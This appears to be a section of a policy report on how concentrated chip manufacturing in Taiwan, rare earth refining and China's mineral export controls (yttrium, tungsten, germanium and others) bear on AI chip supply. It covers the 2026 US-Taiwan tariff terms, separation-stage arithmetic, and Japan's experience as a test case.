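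The American half of the argument, that the United States has reason to defend Taiwan because of its chips, is stronger, since American companies depend on TSMC more than ever. Some Taiwanese politicians oppose the move to Arizona because they fear that the United States will have less reason to defend Taiwan once it can make its own chips. The evidence for this is mixed. Congress committed the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive arms in 1979, eight years before TSMC existed, so chips cannot be the whole reason for American support. Any loss of support should also be gradual, because most advanced capacity will probably stay in Taiwan into the 2030s.

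The factories probably make all-out war somewhat less attractive to Beijing. They do much less to deter a limited blockade, which would put the same supply at risk but which Beijing could choose to lift.

### Chip tariffs and the bargain between Taipei and Washington

Taiwan's government has legal control over most of TSMC's plants, which should give it considerable power by Farrell and Newman's criteria, but it has used this power sparingly. In June 2025 it began to require licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC, in line with American policy. That September it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days. A threat to restrict exports to the United States would hardly be credible, because Taiwan relies on American weapons and perhaps on American forces. Taiwan's influence over the United States comes from the American interest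 in keeping TSMC healthy and willing to invest.

The 2026 trade terms between the United States and Taiwan reflect each side's dependence on the other. In January Taiwan promised at least $250 billion of direct investment by its companies in the United States and another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States agreed to limit its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and to give chipmakers preferential treatment under any chip tariffs it later imposes on national-security grounds.

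The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* on the deal ties that treatment to new American factories. While a Taiwanese company is building a plant in the United States, it may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of these tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company with a new American plant for 100,000 wafers a year could therefore import the equivalent of 250,000 during construction and 150,000 afterwards. To avoid the tariff once the plant is finished, it would have to make at least 40% of its American supply in the United States (100,000 wafers made there and 150,000 imported). That is fairly close to the even split that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, asked for in September 2025 and Taipei rejected.

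So far the quotas offer relief from a tariff that hardly affects AI. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips, but exempted those for American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, finds that the exemption let $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter almost duty-free in the first half of 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, a review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August.

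American technology companies would bear much of the cost if the exemption ended. Stan cites an estimate of $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, one of their trade groups. The group has an interest in a high figure, but the exemption suggests that the US government shares its concern. Taxing accelerators would slow the American AI build-out, and factories in Arizona could not replace the imports for years.

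The threat has still had some effect. Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would pay no chip duties and that others should expect to pay them, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, wants the quotas and exemptions settled before any wider tariff begins, and said of the tariff's timing "the later the better", as 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026) reports. TSMC's extra $100 billion came six months after the January deal. Wei attributed it to demand from American customers, which is plausible given how full the company's plants are. It is therefore hard to say how much the tariff threat contributed.

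The wider trade agreement was still pending in late May, when Washington put the 15% limit into force for car parts, wood products and some aircraft parts, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*. By then the Supreme Court had struck down the general tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. In November American trade officials proposed replacing them with tariffs under a different law, set at 15% for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, according to 三立新聞網's *美公布新關稅對台影響 經濟部解釋* (2026).

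### How the concentration helps Beijing

Taiwan's factories give China a way to threaten American AI without controlling any part of the supply chain. Chinese coast guard ships could begin inspecting cargo bound for Taiwan, which might be enough to keep shipowners and insurers away. Taiwan stores so little gas that Taipei would then have to decide within days how to ration electricity. Beijing could ease the inspections at any time, so it could apply this pressure in small steps, much as it did with mineral licences in 2025.

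A blockade would be far riskier for Beijing than withholding a metal, because it could lead to war and China would also lose Taiwanese chips. But the danger can affect Washington's decisions even if it thinks a blockade is unlikely. The more American companies stand to lose, the more reason a president has to avoid arms sales or official visits that might provoke Beijing, and to keep Taiwan quiet during trade talks. Beijing can then ask for concessions on Taiwan in exchange for calm, as well as for minerals.

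This dependence on Taiwan also complicates American export controls on chipmaking tools. Washington can tighten them to slow SMIC, but if Beijing responds with action around Taiwan, that would put at risk more than 20 times as much new computing power as China makes. Factories in Arizona will reduce that exposure only when they can make and package enough advanced wafers there, and the first packaging plant is not due to open until about 2028.

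## How rare earths are separated and how soon others could do it

Rare earth separation uses well-known chemistry and fairly ordinary equipment, so other countries should be able to build their own plants sooner than China can build a commercial EUV machine. China's share of rare earth refining has already fallen from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). But most of the new output is light rare earths, and the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium will probably stay scarce outside China into the 2030s.

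### Why the elements are hard to separate

Chemists often separate two metals with a reaction that affects only one of them, but few such reactions exist for rare earths. In water, nearly all rare earths form ions with three positive charges, and the electrons that distinguish one element from the next lie too deep in the atom to take much part in bonding. The ions differ mainly in size. From lanthanum to lutetium, each is about 1% smaller than the one before. Separation plants rely on the fact that smaller ions bind slightly more strongly to certain organic acids.

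Most plants separate rare earths by solvent extraction. They dissolve the mixed rare earths in acid, usually hydrochloric in China and nitric in France and Estonia, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*. They then stir the solution with a liquid like kerosene that contains an organic acid. Each rare earth ion that enters the kerosene replaces three hydrogen ions, which go into the water. The kerosene then floats to the top in a settling tank, carrying a slightly higher proportion of the heavier elements than the water below.

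One pass changes the proportions only a little, so the plant repeats it in a long row of tanks. The kerosene flows along the row in one direction and the water in the other, which is called counter-current flow. The heavier element collects in the kerosene at one end and the lighter one in the water at the other. Stronger acid then washes the metal out of the kerosene, which returns to the start. The plant turns the dissolved metal into a solid and heats it to make an oxide.

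An element's distribution ratio is its concentration in the kerosene divided by its concentration in the water. Dividing one element's distribution ratio by another's gives the separation factor, β. If β is 2, one stage can at best double the proportion of one element to the other. To make two products that are each 99.9% pure, the plant has to go from 1 part in 1,000 at one end to 999 parts in 1,000 at the other, which changes the proportion by a factor of about a million. That takes 20 doublings. The Fenske relation, originally worked out for distillation, puts this in general form:

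N = ln[(x₁ / (1 − x₁)) × (x₂ / (1 − x₂))] / ln β

Here N is the minimum number of stages, and x₁ and x₂ are the purities of the two products. The table gives N when both products have the same purity. For comparison, the US Geological Survey lists prices for dysprosium oxide at least 99.5% pure and terbium oxide at least 99.99% pure.

| Purity of both products | β = 1.2 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
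| 99.5% | 58 | 26 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 76 | 34 | 20 |
| 99.99% | 101 | 45 | 27 |

Real plants use hundreds of stages, mainly because each row of tanks makes only one cut, between two neighbouring elements or groups. Each row also needs more stages than the Fenske minimum, which holds only if the plant sends everything back through the tanks and takes out no product. A working row may need about twice the minimum for that reason, and more because the liquids leave each tank before the metals have fully divided between them. Producing ten pure elements takes nine cuts, which at 40 stages each makes 360 stages, plus the tanks that wash the kerosene and recover the metal from it.

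Companies skip separations they don't need. For example, neodymium and praseodymium are costly to separate and can replace each other in magnets, so plants usually sell them together as NdPr.

A separation plant is hard to run, though none of its parts is as hard to make as a Zeiss mirror. A change in the ore or the acid affects one tank after another, and the flows can take weeks to settle again. Operators need to know how each element divides between the two liquids under their own conditions. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* lists this data among the gaps in knowledge outside China.

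Some companies hope to replace the long rows of tanks with chromatography, which passes the solution through a resin that holds some elements longer than others. CSIS says the method gives very high purity but is too slow and expensive for large volumes. It may suit heavy rare earths better, because the quantities are small. The United States imported only about 100 tonnes of heavy rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, not counting yttrium or the metals inside finished goods.

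### How China came to dominate

The United States was the world's leading producer of rare earths until the 1980s. China began to treat them as protected strategic minerals in the 1990s and restricted foreign participation in the industry. Its producers sold cheaply, partly because they spent little on controlling pollution. Such control is expensive because many ores contain thorium and uranium, and processing leaves radioactive residues as well as acid and solvent waste. Mountain Pass in California, once the world's largest source, stopped mining in 2002 after wastewater leaks and years of low prices.

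Beijing has since tightened its control of the industry. It introduced mining quotas in 2006 and extended them to separation in 2012. Officials enforce them with aerial photography, video surveillance and invoice checks, according to the IEA. The government also merged producers into six state groups, and since 2024 only two companies have received quotas: China Northern Rare Earth, which leads in light rare earths, and China Rare Earth Group, which leads in heavy ones. In 2025 the quotas began to cover imported ore, and Beijing stopped publishing the totals.

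Tax rules favour making magnets in China. Chinese rare earth prices include 13% value-added tax, which magnet makers in China get back when they export their magnets. A foreign magnet maker that buys Chinese oxide gets no refund. Lynas, an Australian producer, estimated in 2022 that foreign magnet makers pay 13–20% more for their raw material. China also taxes imports of separated oxides and metals, so foreign producers can compete there only with cheap unprocessed concentrate, as Sanderson points out.

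China has also restricted exports of rare-earth processing technology since at least 2002 and banned them in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

The table shows how China's share grows after mining. The "magnet metals" are neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium. The figures for all mining come from the US Geological Survey, as reported in *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026). For China, they use the official quota, which leaves out illegal mining.

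| Step | China's share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | 69% (US 13%, Australia 7%, Myanmar 6%) | 2025 | Johnston |
| Mining, magnet metals | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
| Mining, light magnet metals | 76% together with Myanmar | 2024 | IEA |
| Mining, heavy magnet metals | 83% together with Myanmar | 2024 | IEA |
| Separation, magnet metals | 91% | 2024 | IEA |
| Separation, heavy rare earths | nearly all | until 2025 | Sanderson |
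| Metal-making | about 91% | 2024 | Sanderson |
| Sintered magnets, the strongest kind | 94% | 2024 | IEA |

### China's reliance on Myanmar

Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, about as much as China. China's clay deposits are running out, and Beijing closed most of its clay mines because of illegal digging and severe pollution. Much of the mining then moved across the border to Kachin State, where companies pump chemicals into hillsides to wash the rare earths out of the clay.

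In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, which is fighting Myanmar's military government, captured important rare-earth mining areas and imposed a 20% levy on exports. Shipments to China fell to just over 300 tonnes in March 2025, 89% less than a year earlier, and China closed border gates in response. Trade recovered quickly once the rebels and China began to talk. The rebels had good reason to settle because hardly anyone outside China can separate their ore.

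Sanderson notes that Beijing began requiring export licences for heavy rare earths a month after the March low, and suggests that Beijing was partly keeping scarce metals for its own magnet makers. This explanation fits dysprosium and terbium well, but it does not explain why the controls also cover samarium, a light rare earth whose oxide sold for under $3 a kilogram in 2025. The shortage shows that Beijing cannot raise its output of heavy rare earths simply by raising quotas.

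### What Japan achieved after 2010

Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths for longer than any other country. In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol vessels in disputed waters, and Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan stopped. Beijing never acknowledged an embargo. The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization in 2012. They won in 2014, and China then removed its export quotas.

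In 2011 JOGMEC, a Japanese state agency, helped invest $250 million in Lynas, which was building a separation plant in Malaysia to process ore from its Mount Weld mine in Australia. The plant began producing light rare earths in 2013. It produced its first commercial dysprosium oxide in May 2025, fourteen years after the Japanese investment.

Those fourteen years are a poor guide to how long the engineering takes, because prices fell after 2011 and a heavy rare earth line would have struggled to make money for most of that time. JOGMEC first invested specifically in Lynas's heavy rare earths in 2023, and production started two years later. A company with a working plant, suitable ore and a committed buyer can therefore add heavy separation fairly quickly, but one that has to start with a new mine will take much longer.

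Japan's total demand for rare earths has also fallen by 30% since 2010. The IEA credits policies developed with industry, though some of the fall may reflect magnet makers' move abroad.

Japan still depends on China for most of its rare earths, including high-purity dysprosium and terbium, after fifteen years of effort to reduce that dependence. China supplied about 76% of Japan's rare earth imports in January 2026, compared with roughly 90% before the dispute, though one month may be unrepresentative, especially as Japan's total imports were down.

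The United States fared worse. Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine when prices were high, but went bankrupt in 2015 after they fell. Its successor, MP Materials, sold concentrate to China for years because it had no working separation plant of its own.

### Plants outside China

MP Materials stopped those sales in 2025 and now separates light rare earths itself. American output of rare earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 4,300 in 2024 and 8,900 in 2025. The 2025 output was still only about 17% of the rare earths in the concentrate American mines produced that year.

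The table lists the main separation plants and projects, with the additional output the IEA expects from each by 2035. The tonnages cover all rare earths, including surplus cerium and lanthanum.

| Company and site | Status in mid-2026 | Additional output by 2035 (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Separates light rare earths, and dysprosium and terbium since 2025 | 17,200 |
| MP Materials, California | Separates light rare earths; heavy line due to start up from mid-2026 | 5,250 |
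| Solvay, France | Separates rare earths; expanding for magnets | 2,000 |
| Neo Performance Materials, Estonia | Separates rare earths | 500 |
| Iluka, Australia | New refinery, with a government-backed loan | 13,500 |
| Arafura, Australia | Planned mine and refinery | 17,000 |

These totals are a poor guide to the supply of heavy rare earths. If Lynas's extra 17,200 tonnes had the proportions of average monazite, they would include only about 100 tonnes of dysprosium and 9 of terbium. Lynas is therefore building a separate facility in Malaysia to process 5,000 tonnes a year of material richer in heavy elements. It has agreed to offer Japan up to 75% of its heavy oxides, which could leave little for American and European buyers.

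The United States remains far behind in heavy rare earths. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) reports that at least five companies were developing processing plants in 2025, but none had sustained commercial production. The country still imported all its heavy rare earth compounds and metals, and all its terbium came from China.

New ore sources are at an early stage too. A Brazilian mine that works clays similar to Myanmar's raised Brazil's rare-earth output from 560 tonnes in 2024 to about 2,000 in 2025, less than a tenth of Myanmar's output. USA Rare Earth has agreed to buy the mine for $2.8 billion.

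The separated oxide also has to be turned into metal. Less Common Metals in England, which USA Rare Earth bought in 2025, is the only proven large-scale producer of both light and heavy magnet metals outside China. It can make about 2,500 tonnes of alloys a year.

### Price floors, equity stakes and stockpiles

Molycorp's bankruptcy left private investors wary, so governments have taken on part of the risk. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to buy $400 million of MP Materials' shares, which made it the company's largest shareholder. The department also lent $150 million for separating heavy rare earths and promised to buy all the magnets from a planned factory for ten years. CSIS reports that the company then raised $1 billion from private lenders.

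The deal also guarantees MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its NdPr for ten years. When the market price is lower, the department pays the difference. At the 2025 average price of $69, that would cost $41 million for every thousand tonnes. By February 2026 the market price had risen above $110, so the guarantee cost nothing at that point.

The reference price comes from Asian Metal, a data company in Beijing, and largely reflects trading inside China. If the Chinese government raised its quotas and the price fell, the US government would have to pay MP Materials more. The guarantee would protect MP Materials but not competitors without one. The US government has offered Lynas the same floor price for oxides it buys from the company, and Lynas has a similar agreement with Japanese partners.

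Stockpiles can be ready sooner than new plants. The IEA estimates that countries outside China would spend about $200 million a year to maintain a stock of magnet materials covering a year of exposed imports. In February 2026 President Trump announced Project Vault, a plan for a $12 billion public-private stockpile of critical minerals, including rare earths, for civilian industry, according to Industrial Info Resources (2026). American defence planners had considered buying 300 tonnes of NdPr oxide and 450 tonnes of magnet blocks in the 2025 fiscal year, but Johnston lists no government stockpile of separated heavy rare earths.

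Buyers depend mostly on China for heavy rare earths, so the best time to build a stockpile would have been before China's licensing rules of April 2025. Heavy rare earths now cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA.

### How soon the dependence could shrink

The most optimistic timetable appears in a Reuters analysis of IEA data, reposted in Vinachem's *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* (2025). It projects that by 2030 the United States will meet about 95% of its demand for the four magnet metals from domestic sources, while China will still supply roughly 60% of the world's. This assumes that companies complete today's projects on schedule. The combined figure also mostly reflects neodymium and praseodymium, which make up nearly all the weight, rather than the heavy metals. The analysis projects that China will continue to dominate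 heavy rare earth processing.

The IEA expects China's share of refining to fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. By then, demand for magnet metals outside China should have grown from about 40,000 tonnes a year to 60,000. Existing refineries and their planned expansions would cover a quarter of that demand, and all announced projects together would cover less than two-thirds. The IEA estimates that meeting all of it would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, including spending on mines and magnet factories.

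More money will not remove every delay. New mines take about eight years on average. Very few companies outside China make stainless-steel separation cells, the furnaces that turn oxide into metal, or the machines for magnet production, and delivery can take several years. Experienced engineers are scarce because most Western plants closed decades ago. China's export controls of October 2025, now suspended, also covered processing equipment. If China reinstated them, new plants would depend even more on the few suppliers elsewhere.

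The IEA also finds that refining projects for critical minerals cost between 20% and more than 150% more to build outside the dominant supplier, and about 50% more to run. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted shipments of sulphur, the raw material for sulphuric acid, and in May 2026 China restricted exports of the acid. Sulphuric acid became the largest cost for some mineral producers.

Falling prices are still the main commercial danger, because a separation plant earns most of its money from a small part of what it processes. A tonne of separated oxides in the proportions found in average monazite was worth roughly $18,000 at 2025 prices. NdPr accounted for about $15,000 of that, and cerium and lanthanum, which made up 63% of the weight, accounted for less than $1,000.

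| NdPr oxide | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price ($ per kg) | 92 | 124 | 75 | 55 | 69 |

The value of each tonne fell by about $14,000 from 2022 to 2024. Sanderson attributes part of the fall to large increases in Chinese quotas. Beijing may not have meant to bankrupt foreign producers, since Chinese manufacturers also wanted cheap material, but the effect on a new refinery would be the same whatever the motive.

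A tripling of rare earth prices would add only about 0.1% to the cost of a car, according to the IEA. Carmakers could therefore afford to sign long contracts at prices that keep a second supplier in business, though each has an incentive to let its competitors pay instead. American weapons makers must stop using Chinese rare earth materials and magnets in January 2027, and CSIS doubts that enough other supply will be ready.

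If governments keep their guarantees in place, the United States could plausibly separate most of the light rare earths it needs by the early 2030s, as Camba expects. Lynas and MP Materials could supply the small amounts of dysprosium and terbium that weapons require at about the same time. Replacing China as the supplier to carmakers and other large civilian users would take until at least the mid-2030s, because it also requires new sources of heavy rare-earth ore and many more metal and magnet plants.

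## Whether mineral controls reach AI chip production

China's mineral controls affect the factories that make AI chips, but no chip factory is known to have stopped production because of them. So far they have raised prices and forced suppliers to draw on their stocks. The rare earth that matters most is yttrium, which protects the inside of etching machines. China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell by 98% in the first nine months of 2026, yet the Japanese memory maker Kioxia reported normal production in November.

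### Where rare earths enter a chip factory

A finished processor contains almost no rare earths, but chipmakers need them in their machines and in a few materials that the machines use up. The magnets and lasers in a machine last for years, so a supply cut-off would delay new machines while existing ones kept running. Coatings, polishing liquids and gases run out sooner, and a factory that cannot replace them makes worse chips or stops.

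Lithography machines move the wafer and the mask with motors that contain strong permanent magnets. Vacuum pumps also contain magnets, as do the deposition tools that knock atoms off a block of material, called a sputtering target, onto the wafer. Toolmakers don't publish how much magnet material they use, but the total must be small. If each of the 374 DUV machines ASML shipped in 2024 contained half a tonne of it, the total would be 187 tonnes, or 0.3% of the 62,585 tonnes of rare earths that Sanderson says China exported in 2025. Toolmakers could probably buy that much from magnet makers in Japan and Germany at a higher price.

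Yttrium is harder to do without. An etching machine removes material with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also erodes the machine's own parts. 王 (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, explains that particles flaking off these parts can land on a wafer and ruin chips, so toolmakers protect the parts with coatings that contain yttrium. The coated parts still wear out and need replacing, but aluminium oxide, the older alternative, wears faster.

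A factory that ran short of yttrium could keep its etching machines going with worn or inferior parts, but its chips would have more defects. Suppose the number of fatal defects rose from 0.1 to 0.15 per square centimetre. The yield formula then gives a yield of 30% instead of 45% for an accelerator of 8 square centimetres, so the factory would make a third fewer working chips even if all its machines kept running.

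Chipmakers also polish wafers flat between steps, often with a slurry of cerium oxide. A factory without slurry would soon stop, but cerium is an unlikely way for China to apply pressure. It is in surplus, mines outside China produce it, and China does not restrict it. Silica slurries can also replace cerium oxide slurries in some steps.

Inspection tools and the machines that cut wafers use lasers containing neodymium, ytterbium or yttrium, but only in small crystals or fibres that last for years. The main lasers in lithography machines use gases. Disk drives, which hold much of the data in AI data centres, also contain small rare earth magnets. Without these magnets, data centres would have to buy more flash memory, which would make storage more expensive but would not affect processor production.

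Scandium shortages have mainly affected phone chips. In February 2026 the Taipei Times reported that American chipmakers were running low on scandium and had asked Washington for help with delayed Chinese licences. World output is only several tens of tonnes a year. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said the shortage put next-generation 5G chips at risk. These chips are radio components, but scandium also has small uses in advanced chip processing and packaging.

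### Gallium, germanium, indium and tungsten

AI processors are silicon chips, while gallium goes mostly into other kinds, such as power converters and the lasers in optical links. A gallium shortage would raise the cost of a data centre before it affected the supply of accelerators. Indium matters similarly because indium phosphide lasers send data between AI servers over optical fibre, and a large cluster of accelerators needs many of them.

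Chipmakers mix a little germanium into the silicon of some transistors in advanced processors so that current flows more easily. They could not simply leave it out of an existing process, but each wafer needs very little, and refiners in Canada and Belgium also produce it. Tom's Hardware reports that China has slowed shipments of germanium and quartz to Taiwan (*China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication*).

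A tungsten shortage could stop a factory more directly. Chipmakers use tungsten hexafluoride gas to fill the tiny vertical contacts that connect transistors to the wiring above. In *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026) find that the gas is still available despite reports that Japanese producers are leaving the business, but they consider the supply fragile because much of the tungsten comes from China and a chipmaker needs 18 to 24 months to approve a new source. Molybdenum can replace tungsten in some layers, but China requires licences for that too.

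The table sorts these materials by what a complete loss of Chinese supply would do. "Licence" refers to Chinese rules in force in early December 2026.

| Material and use | Licence | Likely effect of losing Chinese supply | What would soften it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten gas for contacts | Yes, for tungsten inputs | Could stop production once stocks ran out | Other tungsten mines; molybdenum in some layers |
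| Germanium in transistors | Yes | Could stop some advanced lines | Tiny amounts; other refiners |
| Yttrium coatings in etching machines | Yes | More defects and delayed spare parts | Stocks; aluminium oxide |
| Cerium polishing slurry | No | Little | World surplus; silica |
| Magnets in lithography machines and pumps | Only for some types | Slower delivery of new machines | Japanese and German magnets |
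| Laser crystals | For some elements | Slower delivery of new tools | Small amounts; long life |
| Gallium and indium in power chips and optical links | Yes | Dearer or delayed data centres | Other suppliers; copper cables over short distances |
| Magnets in disk drives | Only for some types | Dearer storage | Flash memory |

### What the Chinese rules cover

The April 2025 licensing requirement, which is still in force, is the rule that affects chipmaking most directly. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) lists samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It covers their metals, alloys, oxides, other compounds and sputtering targets, including the yttrium oxide used in etching machines. Samarium-cobalt magnets always need a licence, while neodymium magnets need one only if they contain terbium or dysprosium.

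In October 2025 the ministry issued six more notices. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they cover five more elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), along with processing equipment, rare earth technology, battery materials and industrial diamonds. The ministry suspended all six notices that November. It later extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

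One of the six, Notice 61, drew the most attention because it applied to goods made abroad and mentioned advanced chips. It would have required a Chinese licence to ship certain foreign-made magnets, magnet assemblies and sputtering targets from one foreign country to another. The threshold was low: listed Chinese rare earths had to make up only 0.1% of the item's value. MOFCOM said it would decide case by case on applications involving three uses:

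- logic chips at 14 nm or below
- memory chips with at least 256 layers
- AI research with potential military uses

The first two also included the equipment and materials for making such chips. The newsletter Geopolitechs observes that the thresholds are almost identical to those in American controls on China.

The notice would have reached AI chips less directly than this wording suggests. Its list of goods includes neither processors nor yttrium oxide. The memory threshold matches flash storage, which has hundreds of layers of cells, whereas a stack of high-bandwidth memory has at most about 16 chips. The controlled material in a complete lithography machine would probably fall below the 0.1% value threshold, which is $250,000 for a $250 million EUV machine. If the machine contained half a tonne of magnets with 3% dysprosium, the 15 kg of dysprosium would have to cost nearly $17,000 a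 kilogram to reach that sum.

But a magnet assembly shipped to a toolmaker could easily exceed 0.1%, and Chinese officials would have had wide discretion over the licence. The notice's template declaration for exporters also applies the threshold to any independently usable item built from controlled parts, which seems broader than the list. Toolmakers would have had to trace the origin of small amounts of metal through several layers of suppliers.

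China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) separately banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The notice also makes anyone in any country liable for passing the Chinese materials on to American buyers. China suspended the ban in November 2025, but exporters still need a licence for each of the three metals, as Mining Technology points out.

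The suspension now runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to the ministry's notice. Press reports give different end dates. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) says both that it runs "through 2027" and that it ends on 27 January.

| Chinese rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first clause | All dual-use goods for the US military | In force |
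| December 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Notice 10 of 2025 | Licences for items related to tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, foreign-made goods, equipment and technology | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
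| January 2026 | Dual-use goods for Japan's military or anything that could strengthen it | In force |

The truce has thus left in place the licences for yttrium and tungsten, the two materials on which chip factories seem most exposed.

### What happened to trade

Most of the effect of China's mineral controls doesn't show up in its total rare earth exports, which Sanderson reports rose 12.9% in 2025 to a record. Magnet shipments fell sharply in April and May, then recovered, and those to the United States were back at their 2024 average by July. Among the controlled oxides, however, dysprosium oxide exports fell to zero in May and terbium oxide exports collapsed.

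This pattern suits a government that wants foreign companies to buy finished Chinese magnets instead of making their own, but it hurts companies that need the oxide itself, including those that coat parts for chipmaking tools. By November 2025, yttrium supplies were running low worldwide, according to *A new rare earth crisis is brewing as yttrium shortages spread* (Jackson, Lampert and colleagues, 2025). One chip industry executive rated the severity of the shortage nine out of ten, according to TechSpot's *The world is running out of yttrium*.

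Supply to the United States has since been irregular. China shipped about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide there in March 2026, more than in a normal month before the controls. It shipped none in May or June and partly resumed in July. 王 adds that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence, because they fear the goods will reach a forbidden customer. Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026) found that two suppliers were turning away some clients. One coating company reserved its remaining stock for engine makers and other large customers. Most of the documented damage is in aerospace.

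### Japan as a test case

China's export controls on Japan come closest to showing what would happen if China targeted a country the chip industry depends on. Japan supplies etching and deposition tools, silicon wafers, chip testers and many chipmaking chemicals. In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would help defend Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military, or for any other purpose that could strengthen it.

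In February China put 20 Japanese organisations under an outright ban and another 20 on a watch list. The banned organisations that Sanderson names work mainly in aerospace, shipbuilding and defence electronics. The magnet maker TDK is only on the watch list. Formally, civilian chip suppliers could therefore still buy Chinese materials.

In practice, China exported only 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan from January to September, compared with 887 tonnes in the same months of 2025. Most of the 2025 period fell after the April licensing rule, so that rule alone had not stopped shipments to Japan. Japan imported more from other countries, including South Korea and the United States, but its total imports still fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. Subtracting China's exports from Japan's totals suggests that deliveries from other countries roughly tripled, from about 90 tonnes to 276. Some of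 the 276 tonnes may have been Chinese material exported before the controls.

Dysprosium imports show a similar fall. TrendForce (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that Japan imported 13 tonnes in the first half of 2026, 82% less than in the first half of 2024, and none in four of the six months. Because the comparison is with 2024, the drop reflects both the April 2025 licences and the controls on Japan.

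The yttrium shortage has reached suppliers to the chip industry. Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes coating materials for chipmaking equipment, opened a sales office in the Chinese city of Shenyang in April. It planned to buy yttrium in China, process it in Japan and sell the product back to Chinese customers. By August, Beijing's controls had left it with too little yttrium to export any to China, so they were also depriving China's own chip industry of a supplier. The company's president said the office might have to close.

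No effect is visible yet further along the supply chain. Kioxia and the aircraft engine supplier IHI both said in November that production was unaffected. Their statements are limited evidence about AI chips, since Kioxia makes flash memory and large buyers usually hold stocks. Japanese officials and traders have warned that car, defence and chip production could suffer within months, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan's industry minister denied that supplies were about to run out, but outsiders cannot check this because the government keeps the size of its rare metal stockpile secret.

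How long Japan can manage with less yttrium depends on who gets it. Japan normally imported about 110 tonnes a month and now receives about 33. No public figure separates chipmaking from yttrium's other uses, so the shares used here are only illustrative. If coatings for chipmaking tools took a quarter of the normal amount, current imports would cover them, provided other users got almost none. If they took half, toolmakers would need another 22 tonnes a month from stocks, even if they received all current imports. New supply is unlikely to come soon, since Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia only by 2028.

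### What a cut-off could cost

High prices alone would hardly affect chipmakers. In November 2026 yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe, 125 times the Chinese price. At the European price, all the yttrium oxide Japan imported in nine months would cost about $340 million, less than 1% of what TSMC earns in a quarter. Chipmakers can outbid almost anyone for scarce material, so they would probably be among the last to run out. The danger is that none may be available, or that a small coating company may fail before its large customers notice.

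Published estimates of the economic damage from mineral bans are fairly low for the metals most closely associated with chips. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that the American economy would lose $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of US output, if China stopped all exports of gallium and germanium. Production of AI accelerators kept growing throughout China's eleven-month ban on sales to the United States. That ban was a weaker test than a complete halt in exports would be, however, because other countries could still buy from China and some of the metal may have reached American buyers through them.

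A shortage that stopped an advanced foundry would be far more expensive. TSMC earns about $3 billion a week, so one lost week would cost it nearly as much as the Survey's estimate for the whole American economy. Its customers would lose more, because accelerators sell for much more than the foundry charges to make them. No published estimate covers this case for yttrium or tungsten, and the loss would depend mostly on how many months of stock TSMC and its suppliers hold.

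China would also struggle to limit the harm from such a cut-off to foreign chipmakers, because Chinese foundries use etching machines from the same American and Japanese companies and need the same spare parts. It could try to protect its own factories by supplying the raw material to domestic coating firms, but foreign toolmakers are slow to approve coatings from any new source. A ban severe enough to stop production at TSMC would probably do some damage to SMIC too, though SMIC would be closer to the remaining supply.

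## Whether the Netherlands, Japan and other allies will keep the controls together

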